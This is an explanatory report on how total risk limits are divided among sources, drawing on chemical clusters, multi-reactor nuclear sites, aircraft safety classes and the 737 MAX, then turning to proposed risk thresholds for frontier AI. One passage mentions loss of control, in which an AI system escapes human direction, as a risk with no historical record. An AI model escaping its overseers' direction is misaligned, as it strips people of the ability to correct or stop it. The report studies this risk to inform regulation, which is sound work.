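Analysts estimate the second factor by comparing the force of the impact with the force the pipe can withstand. Both are uncertain, so each has a range of possible values, and the pipe breaks where the impact exceeds its strength. Some steps, such as predicting how debris scatters, have no established method, so Higo and Miura combine detailed calculations with simplified models and engineering judgement. Their work shows how to count these effects, but a regulator couldn't yet rely on precise figures for all of them.

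Analysts can use the same multiplication for a chemical cluster. At the house near plants A, B and C, the combined risk was 12 in 10 million a year. A tank fire at A, expected once in 10,000 years, added nothing because its heat didn't reach the house. But if the fire has a 5 per cent chance of bursting a toxic gas tank at B, it adds a gas release once in 200,000 years. If such a release has a 3 per cent chance of killing someone at the house, the risk there rises by 1.5 in 10 million a year, or about an eighth.

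Societal risk could rise much more. Suppose one in five of these releases would kill at least a hundred people, and the cluster would otherwise have an accident that deadly once in a million years. The knock-on accidents would then double that frequency. These figures are invented, but in general an accident that would not harm the public on its own can matter because of what is nearby.

The owner of A knows how often its tank might burn, and the owner of B knows how much heat its gas tank can take, so neither can calculate the knock-on risk alone. In a cluster of twenty plants, there are 380 ways for an accident at one plant to spread directly to another, although distance will rule out most of them. The authority doesn't need exact probabilities for the rest if it can make the owners move a tank or build a fire wall.

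### Harm and rescue when accidents coincide

If two simultaneous accidents do exactly twice the harm of one, adding the separate risks gives the correct average harm per year, however dependent the accidents are. If they do more, the sum is too low. For two identical reactors, let m be the harm from a double accident divided by the harm from a single one. Then

true average harm ÷ simple sum = 1 + (m − 2) × frequency of double accidents ÷ sum of the two reactors' frequencies.

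With the Vogtle figures, the true average would be about 10 per cent higher than the sum if a double accident did four times the harm of a single one, and about 42 per cent higher if it did ten times the harm. The error is moderate because only about one in ten of each reactor's accidents also damages the other reactor's core.

At a crowded site, the true average harm can be much larger than the simple sum. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of damaged cores, so that six damaged cores do 36 times the harm of one. The true average harm at the six Korean reactors would then be about 3.7 times the simple sum for earthquakes, but only about 1.2 times for losses of outside power.

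Simultaneous releases from several reactors may do somewhat more harm than the sum of separate releases. Samaddar and colleagues point out that emergency workers reach their permitted radiation dose sooner when several reactors release material, which leaves fewer people to limit the damage. In the NRC's study, however, simple addition seemed good enough for estimating the harm. In a companion paper on the same site, *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examined an earthquake that causes releases from both reactors and their fuel pools. They hadn't yet calculated the combined release directly, but their earlier results for two reactors suggested that they could add the harm from the reactors to the harm from the pools.

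In the worst combination listed in the study, the reactors' releases would give someone living within ten miles about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The pools would add slightly more than that, for a total of about 1 in 500. One or another of the study's eight combinations would occur about once in 30 million years. The resulting risk is much lower than the risk from accidents at one reactor, partly because the study covers only one range of earthquake strength and a few types of release.

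The study also shows when rescue efforts conflict. After an earthquake of the chosen strength, operators have about 10 hours to bring water to the fuel pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the reactor containments. Both tasks need the same portable pumps, water supplies and people. Extra pumps and crews would help most in a fairly narrow range of earthquakes, because the pools can go for days without added water after weaker ones and nobody could save them after stronger ones. Operators can identify this range without knowing the total risk precisely.

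### How aircraft engineers look for shared causes

Aircraft engineers use three kinds of analysis to check that failures they treat as independent really are:

- In common mode analysis, engineers take each combination of supposedly independent failures and look for anything that could cause all of them, such as the same software error, manufacturing fault or maintenance mistake.
- In zonal analysis, they go through the aircraft one area at a time and look for equipment that could harm its neighbours, such as a pipe that could leak onto electronics.
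- In particular risk analysis, they start with one event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a lightning strike, and trace everything that it could damage.

The FAA gives an example of a failure in one system that can affect another. A broken hydraulic line in the brakes may also affect the ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing. The FAA has a separate rule for the loss of braking, but it also applies its general safety rule if the broken line affects the spoilers.

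When engineers find a shared cause, they can often remove it by rerouting a cable, adding a shield or buying a backup part from another supplier. This is usually more convincing than an estimate of how often two systems will fail together. Height gave Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi similar protection. An aircraft manufacturer can make such changes because it controls the whole layout, but no owner in a chemical cluster can decide where the others put their tanks.

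### When a simple sum is good enough

Whether a regulator can safely add separate figures depends on what the limit covers.

| What the regulator limits | Effect of shared causes on the simple sum | Effect of knock-on accidents missing from the separate figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of at least one accident | Too high, so the error is on the safe side | Can be too low if the first source escapes an accident |
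| Average harm per year | About right if harm simply adds up, otherwise too low | Too low |
| Frequency of very large accidents | Can be far too low | Can be far too low |

The last row is the hardest to fix because even a very small shared portion can break a strict limit. Suppose a regulator allowed damage to both Vogtle cores only once in a million years. No more than 0.8 per cent of each reactor's accidents could then involve the other reactor. The NRC estimate is about 10 per cent, or 13 times that maximum. Even if the true figure were much lower, analysts who have to choose between general values such as 20 and 100 per cent could hardly prove that it was below 0.8 per cent.

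A regulator doesn't always need a complete model of every combination to settle a particular case. A smaller study could proceed as follows:

1. List the causes that make up most of each source's risk, and separate those that could affect several sources.
2. Calculate the frequency of large accidents twice, with the weakest and the strongest plausible dependence.
3. For sources close to one another, add the accidents that could spread, including events too small to count as accidents where they start.
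4. Calculate the harm from a few of the worst combinations directly, and check whether the same crews and equipment appear in more than one rescue plan.

If the total stays within the limit even under the strongest dependence, or exceeds it even under the weakest, the regulator knows whether the limit is met. If the answer depends on which is assumed, as it could with the tanks at Hanul, more calculation will help only with better evidence on how the sources fail together. Without that evidence, it makes more sense to separate the sources, give them different equipment or leave a large margin below the limit.

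## Whether a very small share can be shown to be met

Dividing a total limit among a hundred sources makes it a hundred times harder to confirm that each source keeps to its share. Leaving a wide margin for shared causes makes this harder still, because it shrinks each share further.

### How long must a system run without failing?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which is about 5 per cent when λT = 3. An engineer who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that

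λ < 3 ÷ T.

Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The table applies the rule to a fleet that flies ten million hours a year.

| What the engineer wants to show | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
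| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One major condition meets its limit | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 11 days |
| All catastrophic conditions together meet the original total | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3 years |
| One catastrophic condition meets its share | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 300 years |

A few years of the fleet's record can confirm that the total limit is met, but the aircraft's whole service life is too short to confirm that any one failure condition stays within its share.

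Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion of a program. After the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put its chance of running for another t hours without one at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

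Someone with good reason to trust the program beforehand can reach a better figure, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The observer can conclude this only if they more or less believed it before the test began.

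### Why testing software falls short

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

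Testers normally fix the faults they find, so they might try to predict future reliability from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows a failure chance of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the improvement continued at the same pace, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

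Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and showing that it hasn't takes another long run without failure.

Programs that act rarely are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls can't benefit from this, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system might, because it only has to work when something else goes wrong. About 30,000 successful trials would support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, if the trials resemble real emergencies.

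British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, didn't allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, software with that failure probability is just good enough to meet the British cap on a single accident. If the pipe breaks more often, the designer has to add separate protection or make the pipe stronger. This seems the most honest way to use software under a numerical limit, because the designer never relies on a figure that nobody could check.

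### Can good design make up the difference?

Aviation regulators rely on development assurance instead of a numerical limit for software, because they decided that nobody could estimate software errors reliably enough. Littlewood and Strigini call this "some other, insufficient method of certification". They argue that if the 10⁻⁹ figure came from an analysis of accident risk, it should also cover failures caused by design mistakes. They are right, because the figure did come from a limit on accidents. A manufacturer can use up the whole share on component failures and leave none for software errors.

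The usual reply is that tests are only part of the evidence, since engineers also rely on proven methods, redundancy and mathematical proof. Each of these helps, but none seems to close a gap of several powers of ten:

- A development method with n successes in n projects has an estimated chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding next time, if the observer starts with no opinion. After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the next product falls short.
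- Two teams can write separate versions of a program, but they tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. In experiments, such pairs were more reliable than single programs, though much less so than if they had failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the levels aircraft need.
- A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still describe the world wrongly.

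Reliability figures can still be useful. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by Britain's defence ministry, argues that engineers who never measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

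The sociologist John Downer extends the argument from software to whole machines. A test of an engine or a wing reproduces only some conditions of real flight, so engineers have to judge which differences matter, and they can't check those judgements to one part in a billion. He thinks airliners are so reliable largely because manufacturers change their designs slowly and have learned from decades of failures in similar aircraft. Reactor builders have far less experience of this kind.

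Software can become very reliable through long service. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But a regulator approving a new design has no such record for it, and must decide how far the old design's record applies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are.

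### Comparing the totals with the accident record

In 2019 the acting head of the FAA put US airline traffic over ten years at 90 million flights. If flights averaged two hours, that is 180 million flight hours. At the original total of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for aircraft systems, one would expect 18 catastrophic failures. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX.

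The total therefore appears to be well within the limit for these airlines. The record leaves out deaths among cargo crews and accidents to foreign airlines, and it averages over many aircraft types, most of them long in service. A dangerous new type could go unnoticed in that average for some time. The House Transportation Committee thinks the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

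Nuclear power has a much shorter and worse record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and severe core damage has occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The observed frequency of such damage depends on what one counts.

| What counts as an event | Number | Frequency per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each accident | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
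| Each damaged core | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Some people leave out Chernobyl because its design was unlike Western reactors, but they should also leave out the operating years of reactors of the same type. Others would add partial melts at early plants, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, which would raise the frequency. Counting the three Fukushima cores separately is right for measuring damage, but treating them as independent events would exaggerate the evidence, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

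On any of these counts, the record is compatible with the 10⁻⁴ that many countries accept for existing reactors. At that frequency, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. At 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. Few people claimed 10⁻⁵ for the older plants, so the record doesn't refute the figures for new ones, but it doesn't support them either. Confirming 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years for a fleet of 400.

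### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from one angle sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

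*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing classed the danger of unintended activation in normal flight as major. A major condition is allowed to occur once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't apply to it. The Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, concluded that this classification didn't require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

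Boeing chose the class because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a familiar procedure. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have triggered a stall warning that shakes the control column, as well as alerts about airspeed and altitude. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing didn't test repeated activations, or the full tail movement that MCAS could command at low speed, because of the lower class.

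Boeing had at least one warning. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, compared with the four seconds that FAA guidance allows, and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as familiar. In 2013 employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification tasks to Boeing. A long service record is much weaker evidence that an updated aircraft is safe when the manufacturer helps decide which features count as new.

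#### Two crashes and one recovery

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew eventually switched off the electric trim and completed the flight by hand. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew faced the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, the pilots didn't fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

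On 10 March 2019 a sensor fault on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX led to another crash, which killed 157 people. This crew did switch off the electric trim, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the control column. Based on the flight data, they appear to have switched the trim back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. The NTSB found that none of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed.

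#### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

The FAA completed an analysis of the risk to the fleet on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal. It estimated that without a redesign the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes, even with the emergency instructions the agency had already sent to pilots. The House Transportation Committee says the estimate was for 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and included more than 2,900 deaths. Good Morning America gives the period as about 45 years.

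If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, 15 crashes would correspond to between 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. One failure condition would then account for between a quarter and a third of the 10⁻⁷ meant to cover a hundred such conditions. The FAA also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly, which the House Transportation Committee considers far too optimistic. If one in ten did, the estimate would be 150 crashes, and the risk from this condition alone would be at least twice the 10⁻⁷ total.

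The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019. By March 2019 there were only 387 aircraft, and by the FAA's own figures the fleet had about a 2 per cent chance of a crash in the seven months before the fix, at the higher of the two rates. That may have seemed acceptable for a short time, but the estimate depended on the assumption about pilots, which the first crash had already given the FAA reason to doubt.

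Boeing reviewed its own analysis that December. It had not tested the loss of one sensor followed by a wrong reading from the other, a case it "deemed acceptable as failure was found to be extremely improbable". Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA agreed in early 2019. In its later review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail.

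#### How one wrong class can use up the total

Misclassifying a condition can add much more risk than miscalculating its rate. If a catastrophic condition occurs ten times as often as its permitted 10⁻⁹ per hour, it adds 9 per cent to the total of 10⁻⁷. But if engineers wrongly class a condition as major, it may be allowed to occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour. If one crew in a hundred then loses control, crashes occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the entire allowance for all catastrophic conditions. This could happen even if every calculation in the safety assessment were correct.

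A regulator would therefore do better to spend its time checking the severity classes assigned to failures than rechecking the arithmetic. For MCAS, this would have meant putting ordinary crews in a simulator with a faulty sensor and all the alarms it sets off. A trial with a few dozen crews can't confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹, but it can easily show that far more than one crew in a hundred gets into trouble.

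### What each field can learn before a disaster

Accidents can reveal that a very small share has been exceeded long before an accident-free record could confirm that it was met. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Even if all 387 aircraft had flown 3,000 hours a year from then until the second crash, the total would be only 2.3 million hours. If such crashes occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of two in that time would be about 3 in a million. The authorities grounded the fleet, and Boeing could apply the same software change to every aircraft, which is a good way to correct a mistake but came only after 346 people had died.

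Aviation also has enough flights to measure the smaller failures that combine to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault, present on one flight in a thousand, and a second failure that occurs once in a million hours. If the two are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. About 3,000 inspections that find no hidden fault would support the first figure, and three million hours without the second failure would support the second. A large fleet can provide both within months. But if a shared cause produces both failures together once in 100 million hours, the true rate is more than ten times the calculated one, and ruling out such a cause would take 300 million hours without a joint failure.

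Near misses help only if someone recognises them. After the Lion Air crew landed the aircraft, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. He could not name MCAS, the system that had been pushing the nose down, because Boeing had removed it from the pilots' manual.

Nuclear operators also report equipment failures and other small incidents, which analysts use to check parts of their models. But there are only a few hundred reactors, of many designs, so analysts may learn little about one reactor from a failure at another. Regulators can order reactors to shut down, but other sources must then replace the electricity, and a repair may require heavy construction at each site instead of a software update.

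Chemical plants have fires and leaks often enough to provide useful evidence, but the records can be poor, as officials found at Botany. Routine releases of radioactive material are the easiest to check, because an operator can measure what leaves the chimney and use that to estimate the dose to neighbours, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

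## What has been proposed for AI

Writers on AI have adopted these industries' idea that someone should state how much risk is acceptable. They have written much less about how to divide a total risk limit among the companies and models that contribute to the risk.

### From capabilities to risk

An early case for such limits came from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. They distinguish three kinds of limit:

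- A compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵ operations to pick out models that need more scrutiny.
- A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.
- A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points.

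Only a risk threshold resembles the limits in aviation and nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues prefer it in principle, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide on their own whether a company may release a model. They would use it mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, model how a system could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level unless the company added safeguards.

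The NRC similarly derived a core damage frequency from its health goals, but it could estimate how likely an accident was to kill someone living nearby. Nobody has comparable figures for how likely an AI capability is to cause a death. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might even keep a capability threshold that looks too loose according to the risk estimate, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

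They do give one rule for dividing a total. The fewer kinds of harm a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. They cite the FAA, which merged its three limits for rocket launches into one. The same logic applies to companies, since a limit on one of ten developers covers only part of the risk from AI. However, they consider a company's rivals mainly when discussing what to compare its model with.

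Copying another industry's figure wouldn't settle how high the total risk limit for AI should be. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators have tried to estimate how much benefit justifies one death, using aviation companies' revenues as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenues might miss much of the benefit, such as advances in basic science.

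At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk, so a company could keep the promise without stating a probability.

### A limit for society that each developer sets

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written at SaferAI, defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. It recommends that regulators set this tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries. Until they do, each developer should set and document its own after consulting the public.

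The developer then translates its tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for signs of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. Any two of the tolerance and the two thresholds determine the third. In an invented example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, requires a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. If the developer can't reach that level, it must pause development.

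The SaferAI researchers give no rule for deriving one developer's limit from the total risk society tolerates. If all sixteen companies at Seoul adopted the 1 per cent limit and used all of it, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused such damage in a year would be about 15 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent with equal shares, each company's limit would have to be about 1 in 1,600.

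Another example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* allows a 10 per cent chance per year that "an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether this limit covers all such models together or each one. If it applied to each of sixteen developers, the combined chance could reach 81 per cent a year. The budget the SaferAI researchers describe has the same gap, because a developer divides its own allowance among capabilities without knowing what share of society's total it represents.

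They also cite the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour, or one in 114,155 aircraft-years, as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But that limit applies to a single failure condition and is a hundredth of the original total. An AI regulator who used it as the limit on total risk would be much stricter than the British regulators intended. If the regulator applied it to each hazard instead, they would still need to work out how many hazards there are.

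### Comparing each model with its rivals

Many developers estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend this for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that developers state the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

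Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be a world without current AI, or one that already includes competitors' models. A developer could also count the models it expects competitors to release soon, but Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises unnoticed across the industry because the baseline rises too.

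Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and every developer allows itself to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the newest model has a 2.6 in 1,000 chance per year. If all eleven models stay in use and their risks add up, the total is about 18.5 in 1,000 per year, although every developer has followed its own rule.

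Ziosi and colleagues mention a European principle for transport that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Applied to AI, this would stop each model from being riskier than the last, but eleven models that each carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 would still add up to 11 in 1,000. The baseline in the German rule for new transport systems doesn't rise just because a competitor has launched something dangerous, but the rule doesn't limit the number of systems either.

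### What developers use now

Developers most often use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Some, such as Meta, can stop a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, respond by strengthening safeguards. Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models and make different decisions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had accepted more risk.

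The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to include a safety margin when they apply their thresholds. The margin should allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people find ways around. Ziosi and colleagues say developers often leave this margin out.

They also find that developers' safety policies mostly judge each type of risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. A developer could take a weighted sum of the risks, but would have to decide how many dollars of damage from cyberattacks count as much as one death, and how to weigh either against discrimination or a loss of public trust. Engineers in other fields sometimes accept a higher risk in one place if they reduce risk by at least as much elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether such methods would work for AI.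 They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

The EU's AI Act has the right kind of rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Koessler and colleagues note, it requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. British inspectors set the same pair of limits for reactor accidents in 1988, but gave figures for both. The European rule leaves "acceptable" to judgement and applies to one system at a time.

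Some researchers want developers to justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one version that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold for as long as the model is in use. If each model had its own threshold, the total permitted risk would grow with the number of models, as it does with reactors.

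### Dividing the risk of one system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for a single AI system in use. They define its risk R as the expected harm over a given period, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. They then divide the risk among the system's datasets, its hardware and its models:

R ≈ R(datasets) + R(hardware) + R(models).

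Each part gets its own limit. Monitoring software predicts how the system will behave and compares the prediction with what the system actually does. When the two differ, the software estimates which part probably caused the difference and can change how the system uses that part. The division can therefore change as evidence comes in, whereas an aircraft's failure conditions keep the same shares for decades.

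But the three parts are much less separate than reactors. A harmful answer may require dangerous training data, a capable model and enough computing power, so removing any one of them might prevent it. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this. They present the sum as a practical way to assign risk, without claiming that the parts act independently. The effects of interactions are counted in one part or another, depending on how the analyst rates them.

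The method also measures expected harm, which is the wrong measure for a limit on catastrophes because it gives no extra weight to a single large disaster. The software has to infer risk from the system's behaviour, so it may provide little information about a disaster that has no warning signs. Banerjee and Raju prove that a system can stay within its budget, but only under stated assumptions. They suggest that analysts could add terms for other sources of risk, such as interactions among several AI systems, but they don't divide a total among developers.

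### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The main objection to numerical limits for AI is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a limited understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and their possible targets.

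A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, without asking any of them for the overall risk. This makes it harder for an expert to aim for a convenient total. But if analysts multiply the probabilities of five steps and each is half what it should be, the result is 32 times too low.

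Ziosi and colleagues describe newer work in which researchers estimate each step without AI, then use test results to judge how much a model changes it. This method has been applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, there is no relevant historical record to start from.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more hostile criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, though the views are their own. They reviewed safety policies that five developers had issued between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none included a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They think building an AI far more capable than humans would most likely end in disaster.

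They don't object to numbers as such, and think a developer should publish both its estimate of the total risk it creates, including risks nobody has identified, and the amount it is willing to accept. If the estimate exceeds that amount, the developer should stop. Even a guess would be better than nothing, in their view, because others could criticise it. They expect that any figure low enough to justify continuing would be poorly supported.

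A list of separate hazards may not give the total they demand, because it may be incomplete. Suppose a developer identifies twenty hazards and shows that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The sum is 1 in 50,000. If the developer has overlooked one hazard with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the true total is about fifty times as high. No rule for dividing the total limit among the known hazards can correct this. The developer would have to reserve part of the limit for hazards it has missed, and it would have to guess how much.

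Supporters of stated limits reply that companies already have limits, even if they don't write them down. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* makes the same point about choosing safeguards, and adds that most outsiders can't tell what level a developer has chosen. This is a good argument for publishing limits, since a regulator can't add up limits that companies don't disclose. But publishing a limit doesn't make it easier to check whether a company stays within it.

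A rough estimate may still be enough to show that a very high risk exceeds a limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, notes that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2 per cent a year. Even if such an estimate were a hundred times too high, the true risk would be about 200 times the loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues list for accidents with 1,000 deaths. An error of that size would matter a great deal if a developer claimed to be just within its share of the total limit.

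## How each method fares when applied to AI

The five ways of dividing a total risk limit rely on conditions that the older industries meet at least in part:

1. Regulators can count the sources, or at least name a maximum.
2. Someone is responsible for the sum and can refuse another source.
3. Analysts estimate every source's risk on a common scale.
4. They also assess what could make several sources fail together.
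5. Experience corrects wrong figures before the harm is beyond repair.

Aviation meets the first condition only by assumption, and clusters of chemical plants often do not meet the second. The five methods differ in how much they need the first three conditions, but all of them depend on the last two, because an overlooked shared cause or an uncorrected estimate can invalidate any division of the limit.

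| Method | Count of sources | Someone who keeps the sum | Common scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | A maximum, fixed in advance | Only if the maximum proves too low | Needed |
| A separate limit for each source | Not needed | Not needed | Needed if the limit is to be equally strict for all |
| One limit on the sum | A complete list | Essential | Essential |
| A cap on each source and a limit on the sum | A complete list | Essential | Essential |
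| A limit set from fleet size | A forecast | Needed to revise the limit | Needed |

### An illustration with ten models, then forty

Suppose a country accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, that AI causes a catastrophe. It has ten models now and will have forty in a few years. These numbers are invented for illustration, and all figures in the table are chances in a million per year.

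| Method | Limit for each model | Permitted total with ten models | Permitted total with forty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares, assuming ten models | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| A separate limit for each model | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| One limit on the sum | None | 100 | 100 |
| A cap on each model and a limit on the sum | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| A limit set from a forecast of forty models | 2.5 | 25 | 100 |

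If the regulator fixes equal shares for ten models and never revises them, it will permit four times the intended total once there are forty models. The regulator might choose the separate limit of 20 in a million because developers say they can meet it, but even the first ten models could then exceed the total. Under the two methods that limit the sum, forty models fit only if their average risk is 2.5 in a million or less. If the first ten have used up the total, their developers must make them safer or withdraw some before more can be added. The limit based on a forecast avoids this, but the first ten models must then meet a standard four times stricter than the total requires at that point.

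### Equal shares and the trouble with counting models

Equal shares keep the total risk within the limit as long as the regulator assumes at least as many models as there turn out to be. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had found 33 that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny. It couldn't rule out another 22. Where developers published too little about their training, Epoch estimated the amount of computation from test scores. When it tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

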